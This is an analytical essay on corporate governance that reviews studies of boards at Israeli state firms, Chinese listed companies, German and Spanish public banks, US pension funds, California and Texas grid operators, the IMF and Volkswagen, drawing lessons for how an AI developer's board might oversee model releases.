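Records of real board meetings contain little formal dissent. For *What Do Boards Really Do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011) read the minutes of 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings at eleven Israeli companies, covering one year at each company between 2007 and 2009. The state owned nine of the companies outright and about half of each of the other two. Government ministers appointed the directors, and some companies' rules reserved seats for ministry officials or employees.

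On average across the companies, only 3.3% of votes were not unanimous. Boards rejected all or part of the chief executive's proposal 2.5% of the time, and in 99% of cases they had only one option to consider. Yet the minutes show plenty of disagreement before the votes. Even when a discussion ended without full agreement, directors in the minority often voted with the majority, so much of the unanimity came from this habit rather than real agreement.

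Two boards wanted to cut their chief executives' budgets. One told its chief executive to return with a smaller budget. The other board's directors thought the budget was much too large, but the chief executive said that interfering with it came close to a vote of no confidence. They approved it unchanged, and the minutes record their approval.

A habit of seeking consensus can also let directors avoid a hard choice. At another company, people inside and outside the firm disagreed about which accounting assumptions to use, and the choice dramatically affected the results. The directors refused to decide and told the parties to agree among themselves. They took a position only after several months of dispute, when they had no alternative. An AI developer's board could do the same when its safety staff and product managers disagree about a test result, and the model might launch before the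 board decided.

The directors did take an active part, however. They asked for more information on 8% of the issues and took some initiative on 8.1%. In 63% of meetings they did at least one of these things or departed from the chief executive's proposal. But they were most active on matters such as contracts, audits and staff benefits. One board spent two meetings discussing which employees should get company cars. Strategy made up only 1% of all the issues the boards discussed. The boards rejected 4.5% of proposals on personnel and benefits, but only 1% of those on business matters.

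Larger boards were more likely to ask for information and less likely to agree. Each additional director at a meeting was associated with a 28% higher chance of a split vote and a 20% higher chance of disagreement with the chief executive.

These results count somewhat against the claim that constituency directors bargain until nothing can pass. At companies where ministers chose the directors and some seats went to officials or employees, boards approved nearly everything, usually in the form management wanted. However, most of these directors owed their seats to one government, so their sponsors may have had little to disagree about. Ministers also reappointed them regardless of how well they or the company performed, and paid them at most $350 a meeting. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect better-paid directors to be more active.

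One of the companies also shows how much a board depends on the chief executive. As its operating results got worse, the chief executive stopped reporting them to the board. The directors eventually agreed among themselves that they wanted someone else, and some of them made this clear in private. The chief executive found another job, and the company publicly thanked him for his contribution. The board took many months to act, and an outsider would not have known that it had.

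### Dissent that outsiders can see

American companies do not disclose how their directors vote. Chinese regulators have required listed companies to disclose independent directors' votes since 2004, and for *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, Jiang, Wan and Zhao collected 859 proposals that drew dissent from 2004 to 2012. That is very few, since the 2,494 companies listed in 2012 would have considered about 66,000 proposals in that year alone if each voted on as many as a 2004 survey suggests.

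The dissent rarely stopped a proposal, but people outside the company treated it as a warning. Press coverage rose to more than four times its normal level in the week of the dissent, and share prices fell by an average of 2.6%. Banks became less willing to lend, and regulators took more enforcement action.

Jiang and colleagues also compared directors who voted differently on the same proposal, so differences between companies cannot explain the results. Younger directors and those with stronger reputations dissented more often. Independent directors in China can serve at most two three-year terms, and those in their first term dissented less than those in their second, probably because they wanted to please the managers who could help them win reappointment. This supports Gelter and Helleringer's view that the power not to reappoint a director strengthens loyalty, and suggests that an AI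 developer should appoint its safety directors for a single term. A short term would also reduce the motive for deadlock in Donaldson and colleagues' theory, but the board would lose experienced people sooner.

Researchers disagree about whether dissent helps a director's career. Jiang and colleagues found that dissenters later gained more board seats at other companies and faced a lower risk of penalties from regulators. Du, Hou and colleagues (2018) found in *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?* that the market for directors does not reward vigilance in the long run. They point out that controlling shareholders, who may prefer less demanding directors, often decide who sits on Chinese boards.

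Yang reports in *The Economics of Independent Director Exit and Voice* that dissent over financial reporting often preceded a director's resignation. When a new Chinese law sharply raised the fines for failing to detect false accounts, more directors resigned, particularly from companies where false accounts were more likely. The higher penalties drove directors away from the companies that most needed supervision, which is one way Baranchuk and Dybvig's warning about penalties could come true.

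An AI developer could publish its directors' votes on each release, along with their reasons. A lone objector would then have some influence without a veto, since customers, investors and regulators would know about the objection. Executives would also have a strong reason to avoid a split vote, and might fix the problem before the meeting or press the objector to go along.

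## Whether representatives know enough to oversee risk

A director who votes alone against releasing an AI model has to understand the test results well enough to explain what is wrong. Constituency directors may approve bad plans because they favour the sponsors who appointed them, or because they don't understand the plans. In the first case the company should change who appoints its directors, while in the second the same sponsors could keep their seats and send better-qualified people.

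Banks and pension funds offer good evidence because politicians, employees and customers have sat on many of their boards, and their losses are easy to count. Board members' ignorance seems to have caused much of the damage at Germany's public banks. But American pension boards did worst under officials who knew finance fairly well.

### The boards of German public banks

In 2007 and 2008, German banks lost billions in a financial crisis that began with risky American home loans. The Landesbanken, a group of large, publicly owned banks, held 21% of German banking assets but accounted for 43% of the write-downs that Germany's Council of Economic Experts had counted by May 2008.

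Hau and Thum (2009), in *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, examined whether the directors of such banks knew too little about finance. They looked up the careers of 593 supervisory board members at Germany's 29 largest banks, 16 of them private and 13 mostly state-owned. Each person could earn 14 points:

- Education (3 points): a degree in business or economics, an MBA, and a doctorate in business or economics.
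- Finance (6 points): work in a bank, work in financial markets, market work since 1990, market work at the same bank, market work in the United States, and American market work since 1990.
- Management (5 points): consulting, any management job, a top job in finance, a top finance job at the same bank, and seats on several boards.

Hau and Thum then averaged the points across each board. The finance score counts some careers several times. Someone who had traded securities in New York for the same bank in the 1990s would earn all six points for one job.

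Among the directors who represented the banks' owners, the gap was large.

| Owners' representatives | Private banks | State-owned banks |
|---|---|---|
| Had worked in a bank | 36.7% | 14.2% |
| Had worked in financial markets | 36.7% | 10.1% |
| Had worked in American financial markets | 20.9% | 2.6% |
| Had a business or economics degree | 27.3% | 20.1% |
| Had political connections | 5.8% | 48.1% |
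| Average finance points, out of 6 | 1.51 | 0.39 |

Politicians and officials account for much of this gap. They were about as likely as the other owners' representatives to have a business or economics degree, but only 3% had worked in financial markets, compared with 27% of the others. None of the 137 had done so in the United States.

Employee directors at private banks averaged 0.63 finance points, more than the owners' representatives at state-owned banks. Their true score was probably higher, because Hau and Thum recorded only 22% of them as ever having worked in a bank, although most presumably worked for the one they supervised. Biographical details about employee directors were often unavailable, and Hau and Thum seem to have counted missing information as a lack of experience. The same problem could have made little-known local officials look less qualified than they were.

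Among the 25 banks with available loss figures, state-owned banks lost an average of 1.70% of their assets, compared with 0.43% at private banks. IKB, which is counted as state-owned, exaggerates the difference because it lost 10% of its assets. It was legally private in January 2008, although its largest shareholder was a state-owned bank. Without IKB, the state-owned average falls to 0.93%, still about twice the private average. The figures also omit some losses that Hypo Real Estate, a private bank, suffered on a takeover. Including them would narrow the gap further.

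Banks whose boards had more finance experience lost less. A one-standard-deviation increase in the finance score, a fairly ordinary difference between boards, was associated with losses about 37% lower relative to a bank's assets. (Hau and Thum give 46%, but they treat a change in logarithms as a percentage.) Education and management experience were not reliably associated with losses. So appointing an experienced business person may do little for oversight if their experience is in an unrelated industry.

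### Ignorance or political interests?

The finance score explains about 15% of the variation in losses relative to assets, but with only 25 banks, luck could have produced this result. Hau and Thum tested four scores, for education, finance, management and the total, and only finance passed the usual statistical test. A score unrelated to losses has a 5% chance of passing. If all four scores were unrelated to losses and to each other, there would be a 19% chance that at least one would pass.

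A reckless chief executive may also prefer directors who ask few questions, in which case the weak board is a result of the recklessness, not its cause. To address this, Hau and Thum predicted each board's finance score from two facts that a chief executive cannot easily change: whether the state owned the bank, and what share of its directors were political appointees. Banks with lower predicted scores still lost more. However, the predictions were weak, scoring below 4 on the standard measure of strength, where economists usually want at least 10.

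This method also can't separate the effects of ignorance from those of interests. Politicians differed from the other directors in both, so any harm they did to the banks for political reasons would have looked like the result of financial inexperience.

Hau and Thum reply that political interests should have pushed the banks in a different direction. Research on Italian state-owned banks found that they favoured local projects in places where a board member's party had done well in elections. That kind of favouritism would not lead a bank to buy American mortgages. A politician who wants to protect the bank's staff also has a reason to avoid risks that could make it fail. Ignorance therefore seems the better explanation for these losses.

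The directors' most important mistake may have been their choice of managers, years before the crisis. Private banks then earned about €200,000 a year per employee and state-owned banks about €40,000, although profits varied so much that the difference could be chance. Hau and Thum suggest that weak boards may have chosen weak managers, who then took bigger risks to make up for poor profits. Likewise, an AI developer's directors could understand every test report they receive and still have appointed a chief executive who withholds those with the worst results.

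To raise standards, German law has since 2009 required a bank's supervisory board as a whole to have the "knowledge, skills and experience" to do its job, and the financial regulator, BaFin, to approve appointments. *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?* (Hau, Radach and Thum, 2024) reports what happened when the boards of the 17 remaining banks were scored again in 2023. Most scores had risen slightly, but the ranking had changed little and public banks were still far behind private ones. BaFin had rejected very few candidates since 2010. A similar rule for AI developers would probably achieve little unless the regulator defined competence precisely and was willing to reject candidates.

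### Spain's savings banks

The Spanish savings banks, or cajas, had boards made up almost entirely of constituency directors. They had no shareholders; local and regional governments, founders, depositors and employees divided the seats. *Governance, human capital and politicisation of Spanish banks* (García-Cestona and Sagarra, 2022) reports that only 12 of the 45 cajas that existed in 2007 remained by the end of 2012.

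Cuñat and Garicano (2010), in *Did Good Cajas Extend Bad Loans?*, examined why some cajas did better than others after Spain's property boom ended. By July 2009, the share of loans that borrowers were failing to repay ranged from 1.75% to 7.4% across the cajas and averaged about 4%.

The share of directors whom governments formally appointed made no clear difference. Cajas where founders held more seats had fewer bad loans. Going by the paper's table, 11 percentage points more founders' seats went with about half a point fewer. (The text gives 4.9 points, probably because of a misplaced decimal point.)

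Formal appointments are a poor measure of political influence, because politicians often filled seats meant for depositors or employees. Cuñat and Garicano therefore also counted every director who belonged to a party or had held a political post. Cajas with more politicians on their boards had lent less to the property industry, but most of that result came from three Basque cajas. After controlling for differences specific to those three, a board with a ten-percentage-point higher share of politicians was associated with a bad-loan rate roughly a quarter of a percentage point higher. The difference is modest, and the statistical evidence for it is borderline. The Basque cajas had some of the most political boards in Spain and still lent cautiously, so having many politicians on a board does not always lead to bad lending.

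The chairman's background made a bigger difference. The table shows how many percentage points each characteristic added to the share of bad loans, after allowing for the caja's size and the other characteristics.

| Characteristic of the chairman | Extra bad loans (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| No postgraduate education | 0.96 |
| No banking experience | 1.24 |
| Had held public office | 0.82 |
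| All three | 3.02 |

A caja whose chairman had all three characteristics could expect about 7% of its loans to go bad instead of 4%. For an average-sized caja, with €19.8 billion of loans, that is about €600 million more in bad loans. The effect of public office is the least certain of the three.

Cajas whose chairmen lacked postgraduate education were less profitable in 2006, during the boom, and the same seems true of cajas whose chairmen lacked banking experience. This is evidence against the idea that these chairmen took a reasonable gamble that failed, because their cajas should then have earned more during the boom. That explanation does fit former politicians, whose cajas did better in 2006 and worse in the crisis.

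Two cajas in Andalusia illustrate the pattern. CajaSur had three Catholic priests in a row as chairman, none with training in economics or experience of banking. The Church had links to CajaSur's founding body, so a constituency was choosing its own people. By 2009, 7.8% of CajaSur's loans had gone bad. At Unicaja, where an economist with a doctorate had been chairman since 1991, the figure was 2.9%. More of Unicaja's directors had political ties, 65% compared with 45% at CajaSur.

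These results are more relevant to choosing managers than to choosing directors, because a caja's chairman usually had executive duties. Cuñat and Garicano suggest that the rest of the board may have mattered little because it was too weak to restrain the executives. If so, better-qualified directors would not have helped much.

The results also depend on whether one caja is included. Cuñat and Garicano left out Caja Castilla-La Mancha, which the Bank of Spain had taken over, because its reported bad-loan rate of 17.3% seemed to reflect stricter accounting. When it is included, the effect of postgraduate education is no longer statistically reliable. Putting politicians in seats meant for other groups is then strongly associated with bad loans, though only 14 cajas had usable data on this.

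García-Cestona and Sagarra followed 42 cajas and 16 commercial banks from 2004 to 2009. They found no clear effect of a chairman's political past. Years spent at other banks made little difference, but more years at the same bank were associated with lower risk. Banks whose chairmen had a doctorate in business economics or a prestigious MBA had fewer bad loans in the crisis. The two studies seem to have defined banking experience differently. Cuñat and Garicano report that about half of the cajas' chairmen had it, while García-Cestona and Sagarra, who counted only time at other banks, report 7.5%.

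García-Cestona and Sagarra also found that cajas with more employees and depositors on their boards performed better in 2008 and 2009. Where employees held ten percentage points more of the seats and founders held correspondingly fewer, return on assets was nearly 0.4 points higher in those years, though the share of bad loans was no lower. Depositors on these boards were usually small savers who knew little about banking, so expertise is unlikely to explain their good results. They and the employees may simply have wanted the bank to survive. A constituency director's interests can therefore be an advantage when the danger the board is supposed to prevent would also hurt the director's sponsor.

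### Pension officials who knew finance

American public pension funds invest the retirement savings of government employees. Their boards mix state officials, their appointees, trustees elected by workers and representatives of the public. The law often fixed this mix decades ago, so a fund's recent results can't have determined the makeup of its board. This makes it easier to separate cause from effect than it was at the banks.

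In *Political Representation and Governance*, Andonov, Hochberg and Rauh (2016) studied how these boards invested in private equity. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Rauh teaches, their data covered 212 funds and thousands of investments made between 1990 and 2011. Funds with more state officials on their boards earned worse returns. These funds chose the wrong categories of investment and chose badly within each category.

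State officials did badly despite having relatively strong financial education and experience. This seems to be partly because they chose investments for political reasons, and their results were worse where the finance industry had given more in political contributions. Boards dominated by elected workers also did worse than others because they lacked financial experience, but the gap was smaller.

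Inexperience therefore explains the smaller of the two gaps. Training the officials would have done little to close the larger one, because they already knew enough to invest better. A director appointed by an investor who has a background in AI research might be more like these officials than like the elected workers. Such a director could understand a safety test and still have a reason to play down the result.

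Political directors can be valuable in other settings. Andonov and colleagues cite earlier research in which directors' political connections helped companies win government contracts and borrow more cheaply. But those benefits go to the company, and an AI developer with political connections may face less outside scrutiny of its safety.

### When expertise leads to more risk

Directors who understand a risk may be more willing to take it. In García-Cestona and Sagarra's data, 40% of commercial banks' chairmen had worked at another bank, far more than at the cajas. Yet the commercial banks took more risk before the crisis on two of the four measures. Chairmen with the highest qualifications also tended to take more risk over the whole period, though the evidence is weaker. During the crisis, the commercial banks managed their risks better, and on some measures the highly qualified chairmen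 did too.

Studies from other countries do not settle the question. Many of the studies that Hau and colleagues list link directors' expertise to higher returns, but two, covering 75 and 125 banks, found that financial-market experience had mixed effects on risk.

Taking more risk and managing it well can suit a bank's shareholders, but it is less reassuring at an AI developer. A bank can stop lending when borrowers begin to miss payments, while a developer can't undo an attack already carried out with its model. Expertise also doesn't make a sponsor care about harm to outsiders, as the example of the three-month delay showed.

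Losses are also a poor measure of how well directors did their job. Santos (2014) points out that few Spanish borrowers defaulted in roughly the first decade of the euro, when the cajas were making the loans that later failed. Judged by their losses in 2006, the boards would have seemed to be doing well. By 2009, the losses showed which cajas had lent most to the property industry, but some cajas may have avoided it only because their region had other industries to lend to. A researcher would need the board minutes to learn whether the directors had questioned those loans.

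### What would count as experience at an AI developer

Hau and Thum's finance points have fairly close equivalents in AI. The right-hand column below is only a suggestion.

| Finance experience at a bank | Equivalent at an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Has worked in a bank | Has worked for an organisation that builds or tests advanced AI models |
| Has worked in financial markets | Has personally trained or tested such models |
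| Has done so since 1990 | Has done so in the past three years |
| Has done so at the same bank | Has done so at the same developer |
| Has done so in the United States, where the risky loans came from | Has tested models for the dangers the board worries about most, such as help with cyberattacks |

Experience goes out of date much faster in AI than in finance. Hau and Thum treated market experience as recent if a director had gained it within the previous 18 years. An AI researcher who left the field 18 years ago would never have worked with a large language model.

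David Vélez and Robin Vince, the two bank chief executives on OpenAI's boards, would do well on Hau and Thum's test but probably badly on this one. Credit Suisse, the Swiss bank that suffered a liquidity crisis in 2023, had the opposite problem. Hau and colleagues quote the journalist Dirk Schütz on its board appointments in 2015, which included Sebastian Thrun, an expert on self-driving cars, and a vice-chairman who ran a pharmaceutical company. One troubled bank is limited evidence, but it shows that an impressive career in one industry can get someone a seat overseeing risks in another.

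It is unclear how many experts a board needs. Hau and Thum used the average score because they had too few banks to test whether one or two experts would be enough. In an invented example, an expert has a 60% chance of noticing that a summary hides a dangerous test result, and any other director has a 10% chance. If the directors read the summary independently, the chance that at least one member of a seven-person board notices is 52% with no experts, 79% with one, 91% with two and 96% with three.

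The first expert adds the most, but one expert may notice a problem and still be unable to stop a release. If that expert disagrees with the chief executive, the other directors have to decide whom to believe, and they may not be able to follow the argument. A second expert who independently reaches the same conclusion could make that decision much easier. Two experts with different employers and backgrounds would therefore be more useful than two former colleagues.

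The people with the most relevant experience often gained it at an AI developer, and may still own its shares or hope to work there again. Hau and Thum gave directors credit for having worked at the same bank, but conceded that this might make the directors less independent. The pension results are a reason to take that concern seriously. A developer could look for directors at universities and outside testing organisations, or among former employees who have sold their shares. It should probably accept somewhat less inside knowledge to get a director who gains nothing from a release.

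A career history is only a rough guide to what someone can do. Before appointing a safety director, a developer could give each candidate an old test report with a known flaw, along with management's summary of it, and see who finds the flaw.

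## Stakeholder boards in power grids, international bodies and Volkswagen

Electricity grids are a closer comparison with AI safety than banks. A grid operator has to pay every year to prevent a failure that may not happen for decades, and most of the harm from such a failure falls on people with no seat on its board. California and Texas both gave board seats to groups with a stake in their electricity markets, and each changed its board after a crisis.

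### California's grid board

The California Independent System Operator runs most of the state's high-voltage grid. California set it up in 1996 while deregulating electricity and filled its board with stakeholders, meaning people from groups with an interest in its decisions. Wholesale prices jumped in the summer of 2000. By December the operator was declaring emergencies because its reserves had fallen below 5%, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *FERC uncaps California power prices* (2000).

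The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity in the United States, found that the board could not decide "complex and divisive issues" and had become ineffective. It also worried that people saw the members as open to influence. FERC's *Order Directing Remedies for California Wholesale Electric Markets* (2000) required the operator to replace them with directors independent of the companies in the market. FERC had proposed seven voting members. One would be the operator's chief executive, and the outgoing board would choose the other six from a consultant's lists. Until the new board was ready, managers would make the decisions and the stakeholders would only advise them, which would have left the managers with no board above them for weeks or months.

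FERC reported apparently unanimous support for disbanding the stakeholder board among commenters, including utilities and power traders. That is strong evidence against the board, because it was supposed to represent companies like these, among others. The evidence about why it failed is weaker, since FERC's discussion of the board gives no example of a decision it could not make. That makes it hard to tell whether the members were defending their sponsors or honestly disagreed.

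The crisis also had causes outside the boardroom. FERC's staff blamed hot weather, scarce and expensive generation, and market rules that forced the big utilities to buy at volatile short-term prices. They also found signs that sellers could have used their market power to raise prices. A more decisive board might have dealt with some of these problems sooner, but it could not have added generating capacity.

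Another stakeholder board ran the California Power Exchange, the market where the utilities had to trade. The Center for Energy Efficiency and Renewable Technologies told FERC that this board had always acted cooperatively and productively. Though only one group's opinion, this is a reason to doubt that stakeholder boards always deadlock.

California acted before FERC's order could take effect. On 18 January 2001, FERC later recounted, the legislature authorised a board of five people, all appointed by the governor, Gray Davis. According to the grid operator, CAISO, state law barred anyone affiliated with a company in the market from serving.

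FERC had already rejected letting the state choose every director. Enron, Reliant and several other power companies had urged FERC to give California's officials no role at all, because the officials would bring political pressure. These companies also had their own reasons to fear a board that answered to an elected governor during a price crisis.

In July 2002, FERC found that the California ISO's state-controlled board could not run the grid without discriminating between its users, and said the board was holding up changes to the electricity market (FERC, 2002). An audit had recommended an independent board with a separate, formal committee for stakeholders, and FERC ordered the operator to adopt a two-tier arrangement by January 2003.

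The governor's appointees voted not to disband, according to *Davis, Energy Board Defy U.S. Order* (Los Angeles Times, 2002). Two years later, a federal appeals court ruled that FERC had no authority to replace them. It called the attempt an "unprecedented invasion of internal corporate governance" (Los Angeles Times, 2004).

Whether the governor's board did better than the stakeholders depends on whether deadlock or loyalty to the state is the worse problem. FERC's main complaint changed from the board's indecision to its service to the state, which suggests that having one sponsor instead of many may have ended the deadlock. But FERC was not a neutral judge, because it was fighting the state for control of the grid.

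The ruling also matters for AI developers, because a regulator may see that a developer's board is failing but have no legal power to change it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reduced this risk at OpenAI by getting the company to agree to their conditions.

### Texas before and after the 2021 blackout

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of Texas. State law gave its board 16 seats, according to ERCOT (2021). Eight went to representatives of different parts of the electricity market, including consumers. Three went to people who served because of another post they held, and five to "unaffiliated" directors with no ties to any part of the market.

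The board elected a new chair and vice chair on 9 February 2021, days before a severe winter storm, according to Power Magazine. At its meeting the week before the blackout, the board discussed the storm for less than 40 seconds, according to *Sally Talberg*, KSAT's collection of local news reports about the new chair. The chief executive mentioned the weather and moved on. At one point more than 4.5 million customers had no power, and the storm and blackout killed dozens of people, according to The Texas Tribune (2021).

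Bargaining between sponsors doesn't explain this failure very well, because directors who spent only 40 seconds on the danger were not negotiating over it. In earlier years, power companies might have resisted paying for protection against the cold, which could have kept the subject off the agenda. A simpler explanation is that the directors assumed the managers were handling the storm, an assumption any kind of board could make.

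The public blamed the unaffiliated directors in particular, because some of them lived outside Texas. All four then serving resigned, and a candidate for the fifth seat withdrew. Only one of the eight market representatives, each of whom had a sponsor, resigned with them.

Their departure left the board without a leader, because it could not appoint a chair or vice chair without unaffiliated directors. It also expected to need a new chief executive from early May. In April, ERCOT (2021) said its nominating committee was not expected to go ahead with a search, because the legislature was considering bills to change the board. An AI developer that requires an independent chair should decide in advance who takes over if all the independent directors leave at once, which is most likely just after an accident.

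In June 2021 Texas passed a law requiring ERCOT's directors to live in the state. The committee selecting them included the chief executive of the petrol station chain Buc-ee's and former chairs of two state university boards, according to the radio station Fox Sports 1510. The residency rule addressed the public's complaint, but living in Texas doesn't help a director judge whether power plants will run in extreme cold.

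It would also take a long time to find out whether the new directors are better, because a few winters without a blackout would prove little. A better test would be to compare what the old and new boards asked managers about winter preparations and what the managers changed as a result.

### The IMF's 24 directors

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in financial trouble and reviews its members' economies. Its board consists almost entirely of constituency directors. In *Governance of the IMF* (2008), the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which is separate from management, examined how well that board worked.

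The IMF had 185 member countries and 24 directors in 2008. The five largest shareholders each appointed a director, and the other countries elected 19. Sixteen of the directors represented groups of countries, averaging 10.9 countries each. The average at the Global Environment Facility, which also groups countries into constituencies, was 7.6. An IMF director had to cast all of a group's votes the same way, even when its members disagreed.

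A country's votes in the International Monetary Fund depend on its quota, which is its share in the Fund. The United States had almost 17% of the votes, while one director cast less than 1.5% on behalf of 23 African countries. Some decisions need 85% of the votes, so the United States could block them on its own.

In practice, the board very rarely votes. The chair judges the "sense of the meeting" and sums it up in writing. More than four-fifths of the board members who answered a survey said these summaries were sometimes or often vague or contradictory. Vagueness makes agreement easier, but it leaves managers to work out what the board wanted. If an AI developer's board "broadly supported more testing" without naming the tests, its executives would be similarly free to choose them.

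The evaluators rated effectiveness as the strongest part of the Fund's governance, especially in a financial crisis, and did not find the board deadlocked. But much of the Fund's speed came from bypassing the board. A small group of senior officials, often from the G7 countries, would agree on a plan through calls and private meetings with few official minutes. The Fund's managers then brought the plan to the board for approval. Most member countries had no part in it until then, and it was difficult to hold anyone responsible afterwards. At an AI developer, the chief executive, the main investor and the computing supplier could settle the response to an accident in the same way before the other directors met.

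The board was weaker at strategy and at supervising management. It mostly reacted to proposals, and it left the design of the Fund's new medium-term strategy in 2006 to management.

| View or experience | Share of board members |
|---|---|
| The board does too little to assess management's performance | 80% |
| Ways of holding the board itself accountable are inadequate or don't exist | 55% |
| They sometimes face a conflict between representing their governments and serving the Fund | More than half |
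| They can criticise staff and management without fear only on some issues, or rarely | 36% |
| The board adds significant value to the regular reviews of countries' economies | 20% |

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office (2008) received 94 replies to its survey, a response rate of 57%. Directors who say they supervise management too little may simply want more power, but the office also concluded from interviews and documents that they supervise it too little.

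The third row is a rare direct measure of divided loyalty. In follow-up interviews, directors said these conflicts mostly concerned administration or minor policies, which suggests sponsors' interests rarely distorted the biggest decisions. But as Gelter and Helleringer argued, directors can favour a sponsor without noticing, and they wouldn't report this in a survey.

Fear of criticising management was most common among those who depended on the Fund. Among directors from low-income countries, 67% said they could criticise its staff freely only on some issues, or rarely. Directors may therefore be cautious when their sponsors need something from the organisation. The same could happen if an AI developer gave a board seat to a business customer that relied on early access to its models.

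Directors served a median term of 23 months, and board members said a newcomer needed six months to a year to become fully effective, so some would have spent about half their term learning. Governments considered knowledge of the financial sector essential, but directors and staff both ranked it among the board's weakest skills.

Directors had moved much of their discussion into writing, submitting more than 4,000 statements a year, many of which repeated the staff's reports or each other. The average time spent on an item had fallen from 2.6 hours to 1.6, and only about four of the 24 directors attended a typical review of a country's economy, while the rest sent deputies or advisers. Directors can use written statements to show their governments that they have spoken up, but they do little to change their colleagues' minds this way.

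### Why defending members and supervising managers conflict

*Executive Boards in International Organizations* (Martinez-Diaz, 2008) compares the IMF's board with those of eleven other bodies. It argues that international boards have four roles: protecting member governments' interests, checking management's performance, giving members a voice and thinking about strategy. The IMF's board was good at protecting governments' interests, but at the expense of the other three roles.

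A director who protects a government's interests has to depend on that government. Short terms help, because they stop directors from identifying too closely with the organisation. The board must also be involved in the details of the organisation's business, so that it can step in whenever a member's interests are at stake.

But a board can judge a chief executive fairly only if it can separate the chief executive's decisions from its own. The IMF's board reviewed and approved almost every management decision, so criticising a failed policy would often have meant criticising itself. An AI developer's safety committee could create the same problem if it helped managers write a testing plan and later had to judge whether the plan was good enough. It would do better to set the standard that the tests must meet and leave the design to the managers.

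The Fund kept this kind of board and tried to improve it. *Governance of the IMF* (Kim, de Las Casas and Abrams, 2018) reviewed the changes ten years later. Emerging economies had gained votes, and elected directors had replaced the five appointed ones. The board had begun to evaluate itself and to give the managing director yearly feedback. Informal meetings, where directors could comment on plans early, had grown from 15% to 35% of the board's time.

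The board still normally decided by consensus, and many directors still felt that management dominated. Ten years of better procedures had changed the board's habits more than its power over management. Directors and staff also saw their relationship differently. In a new survey, 90% of senior staff said that they consulted directors early, while half of the respondents from directors' offices said that staff carried out the board's instructions adequately but often late. Only 29% of the people in those offices replied, so Kim and colleagues relied mainly on interviews and documents.

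### Volkswagen's agreeable board

From 2007 to 2015, Volkswagen fitted at least eleven million vehicles with a device that cheated emissions tests and hid nitrogen oxide emissions of up to 40 times the legal limit. This happened even though several of the company's sponsors had a lot of money at stake, which should have made them careful supervisors.

Elson, Ferrere and Goossen (2015), in *The Bug At Volkswagen*, blame the make-up of the company's supervisory board. The table uses figures from their 2016 summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, also titled *The Bug at Volkswagen*.

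| Group | Share of the company | Shareholder votes | Board seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porsche and Piëch families | 31.5% | 50.7% | 5 |
| State of Lower Saxony | 12.4% | 20% | 2 |
| Qatar Holding (15.4% of the company) and all other shareholders | 56.1% | 29.3% | 3 |
| Employees | – | – | 10 |

Employees and the state of Lower Saxony together held 12 of the 20 seats on Volkswagen's board, and both wanted the company to employ more people. The investors who owned most of the company had three seats. A special law also required 80% of shareholders' votes for major decisions, which gave Lower Saxony a veto.

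Elson and colleagues argue that a board supervises the workforce partly through the managers, so employees on the board help supervise themselves. Shareholders' representatives at German companies often respond by doing the important work informally with managers. The full board then meets less often and gets its papers late, so it supervises poorly.

The families could have been that check, but their leader was Ferdinand Piëch, Volkswagen's chief executive until 2002 and later chairman of its supervisory board. According to Elson and colleagues, he cared more about building the world's biggest carmaker than about profit. He owned 10% of the holding company through which the families held their 31.5% of Volkswagen, so only about 3 cents of each euro the company gained or lost was his. Elson adds in *Ethics, Emissions And Omissions At Volkswagen* that Piëch got his wife a seat on the board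 although she had no corporate experience.

Growth suited Piëch, who got a bigger company, and the employees and the state, who got more jobs. Elson and colleagues conclude that nobody on the board had the distrust of management that might have led them to ask how Volkswagen was selling so many diesel cars within the emissions rules.

A dispute in 2015 showed that a chief executive who kept enough sponsors happy could survive an attack by the most powerful person on the board. Piëch tried to remove Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive he had chosen himself. But the premier of Lower Saxony, the head of the works council (which represents employees) and Piëch's cousin Wolfgang Porsche all supported Winterkorn, and Piëch had to resign instead.

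### Testing the case against Volkswagen's board

Elson and colleagues attribute the Volkswagen scandal both to a conflict between the sponsors' aims and to those aims being too closely aligned, which are hard to reconcile. The second explanation fits the events better, because the board readily agreed on growth. Its problem was therefore domination by like-minded sponsors, which a majority vote cannot fix.

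AI developers face this danger too. A board with an investor, a computing supplier and an employee who owns shares looks diverse, but all three would probably gain from a fast release.

The argument has other weaknesses. Elson and colleagues accept that misconduct throughout the company appears to have been the main cause, and they do not show that the supervisory board knew about the cheating. Elson's shorter article also blames a German law that encouraged boards to cut executives' pay when they laid off workers. Germany passed that law after the financial crisis, and the cheating began in 2007, so the law can't explain why the cheating started, though it might have helped it continue.

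Germany gives employees half the board seats at all its largest companies, so this rule alone can't explain why Volkswagen cheated when others did not. Volkswagen also had a dominant family and a state shareholder, and this combination was much rarer. Its rarity makes the argument more plausible but leaves few similar companies on which to test it.

Independent directors have also missed reckless risks, as JPMorgan Chase's did before the "London Whale" losses. That case shows only that independence is not enough to prevent a disaster. Researchers would have to compare how often disasters happen under both kinds of board to learn whether Volkswagen's kind is more dangerous.

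If 100 companies had stakeholder boards like Volkswagen's, 1,000 had independent boards, and 2% of each group had a major scandal within ten years, there would be two scandals in the first group and 20 in the second. A critic could write a convincing history of either group's scandals, but readers could not tell from it that the risk was the same in both groups.

All four cases also became prominent because something had gone wrong. California had a price crisis, Texas had a blackout, Volkswagen had a scandal, and people were questioning the IMF's legitimacy when its evaluators began work. A stakeholder board that prevents a blackout is unlikely to prompt an inquiry, so these cases can't show how often such boards fail. They are still evidence that a type of failure is possible and of how it happened, and they can disprove a claim that stakeholder boards always deadlock.

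### What representation can still offer

The best argument for representation in these cases is legitimacy. The IMF's evaluators credited its board with giving every member country some representation while avoiding the paralysis of bodies where each country has its own seat. A former director told Kim and colleagues that the board's approval turns the staff's analysis into an official position of the international community. Governments might similarly take an AI developer's decision to withhold a model more seriously if people from outside the company had helped make it.

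People may also be more willing to carry out a decision they had a part in. The IMF's evaluators thought that bringing crisis plans to the board helped members see the decision as their own, even though the board had little influence over the details. When FERC ordered a new board in California over the state's objections, the state resisted until it won in court. A computing supplier that had no say in a long delay might likewise look for a way out of its contract.

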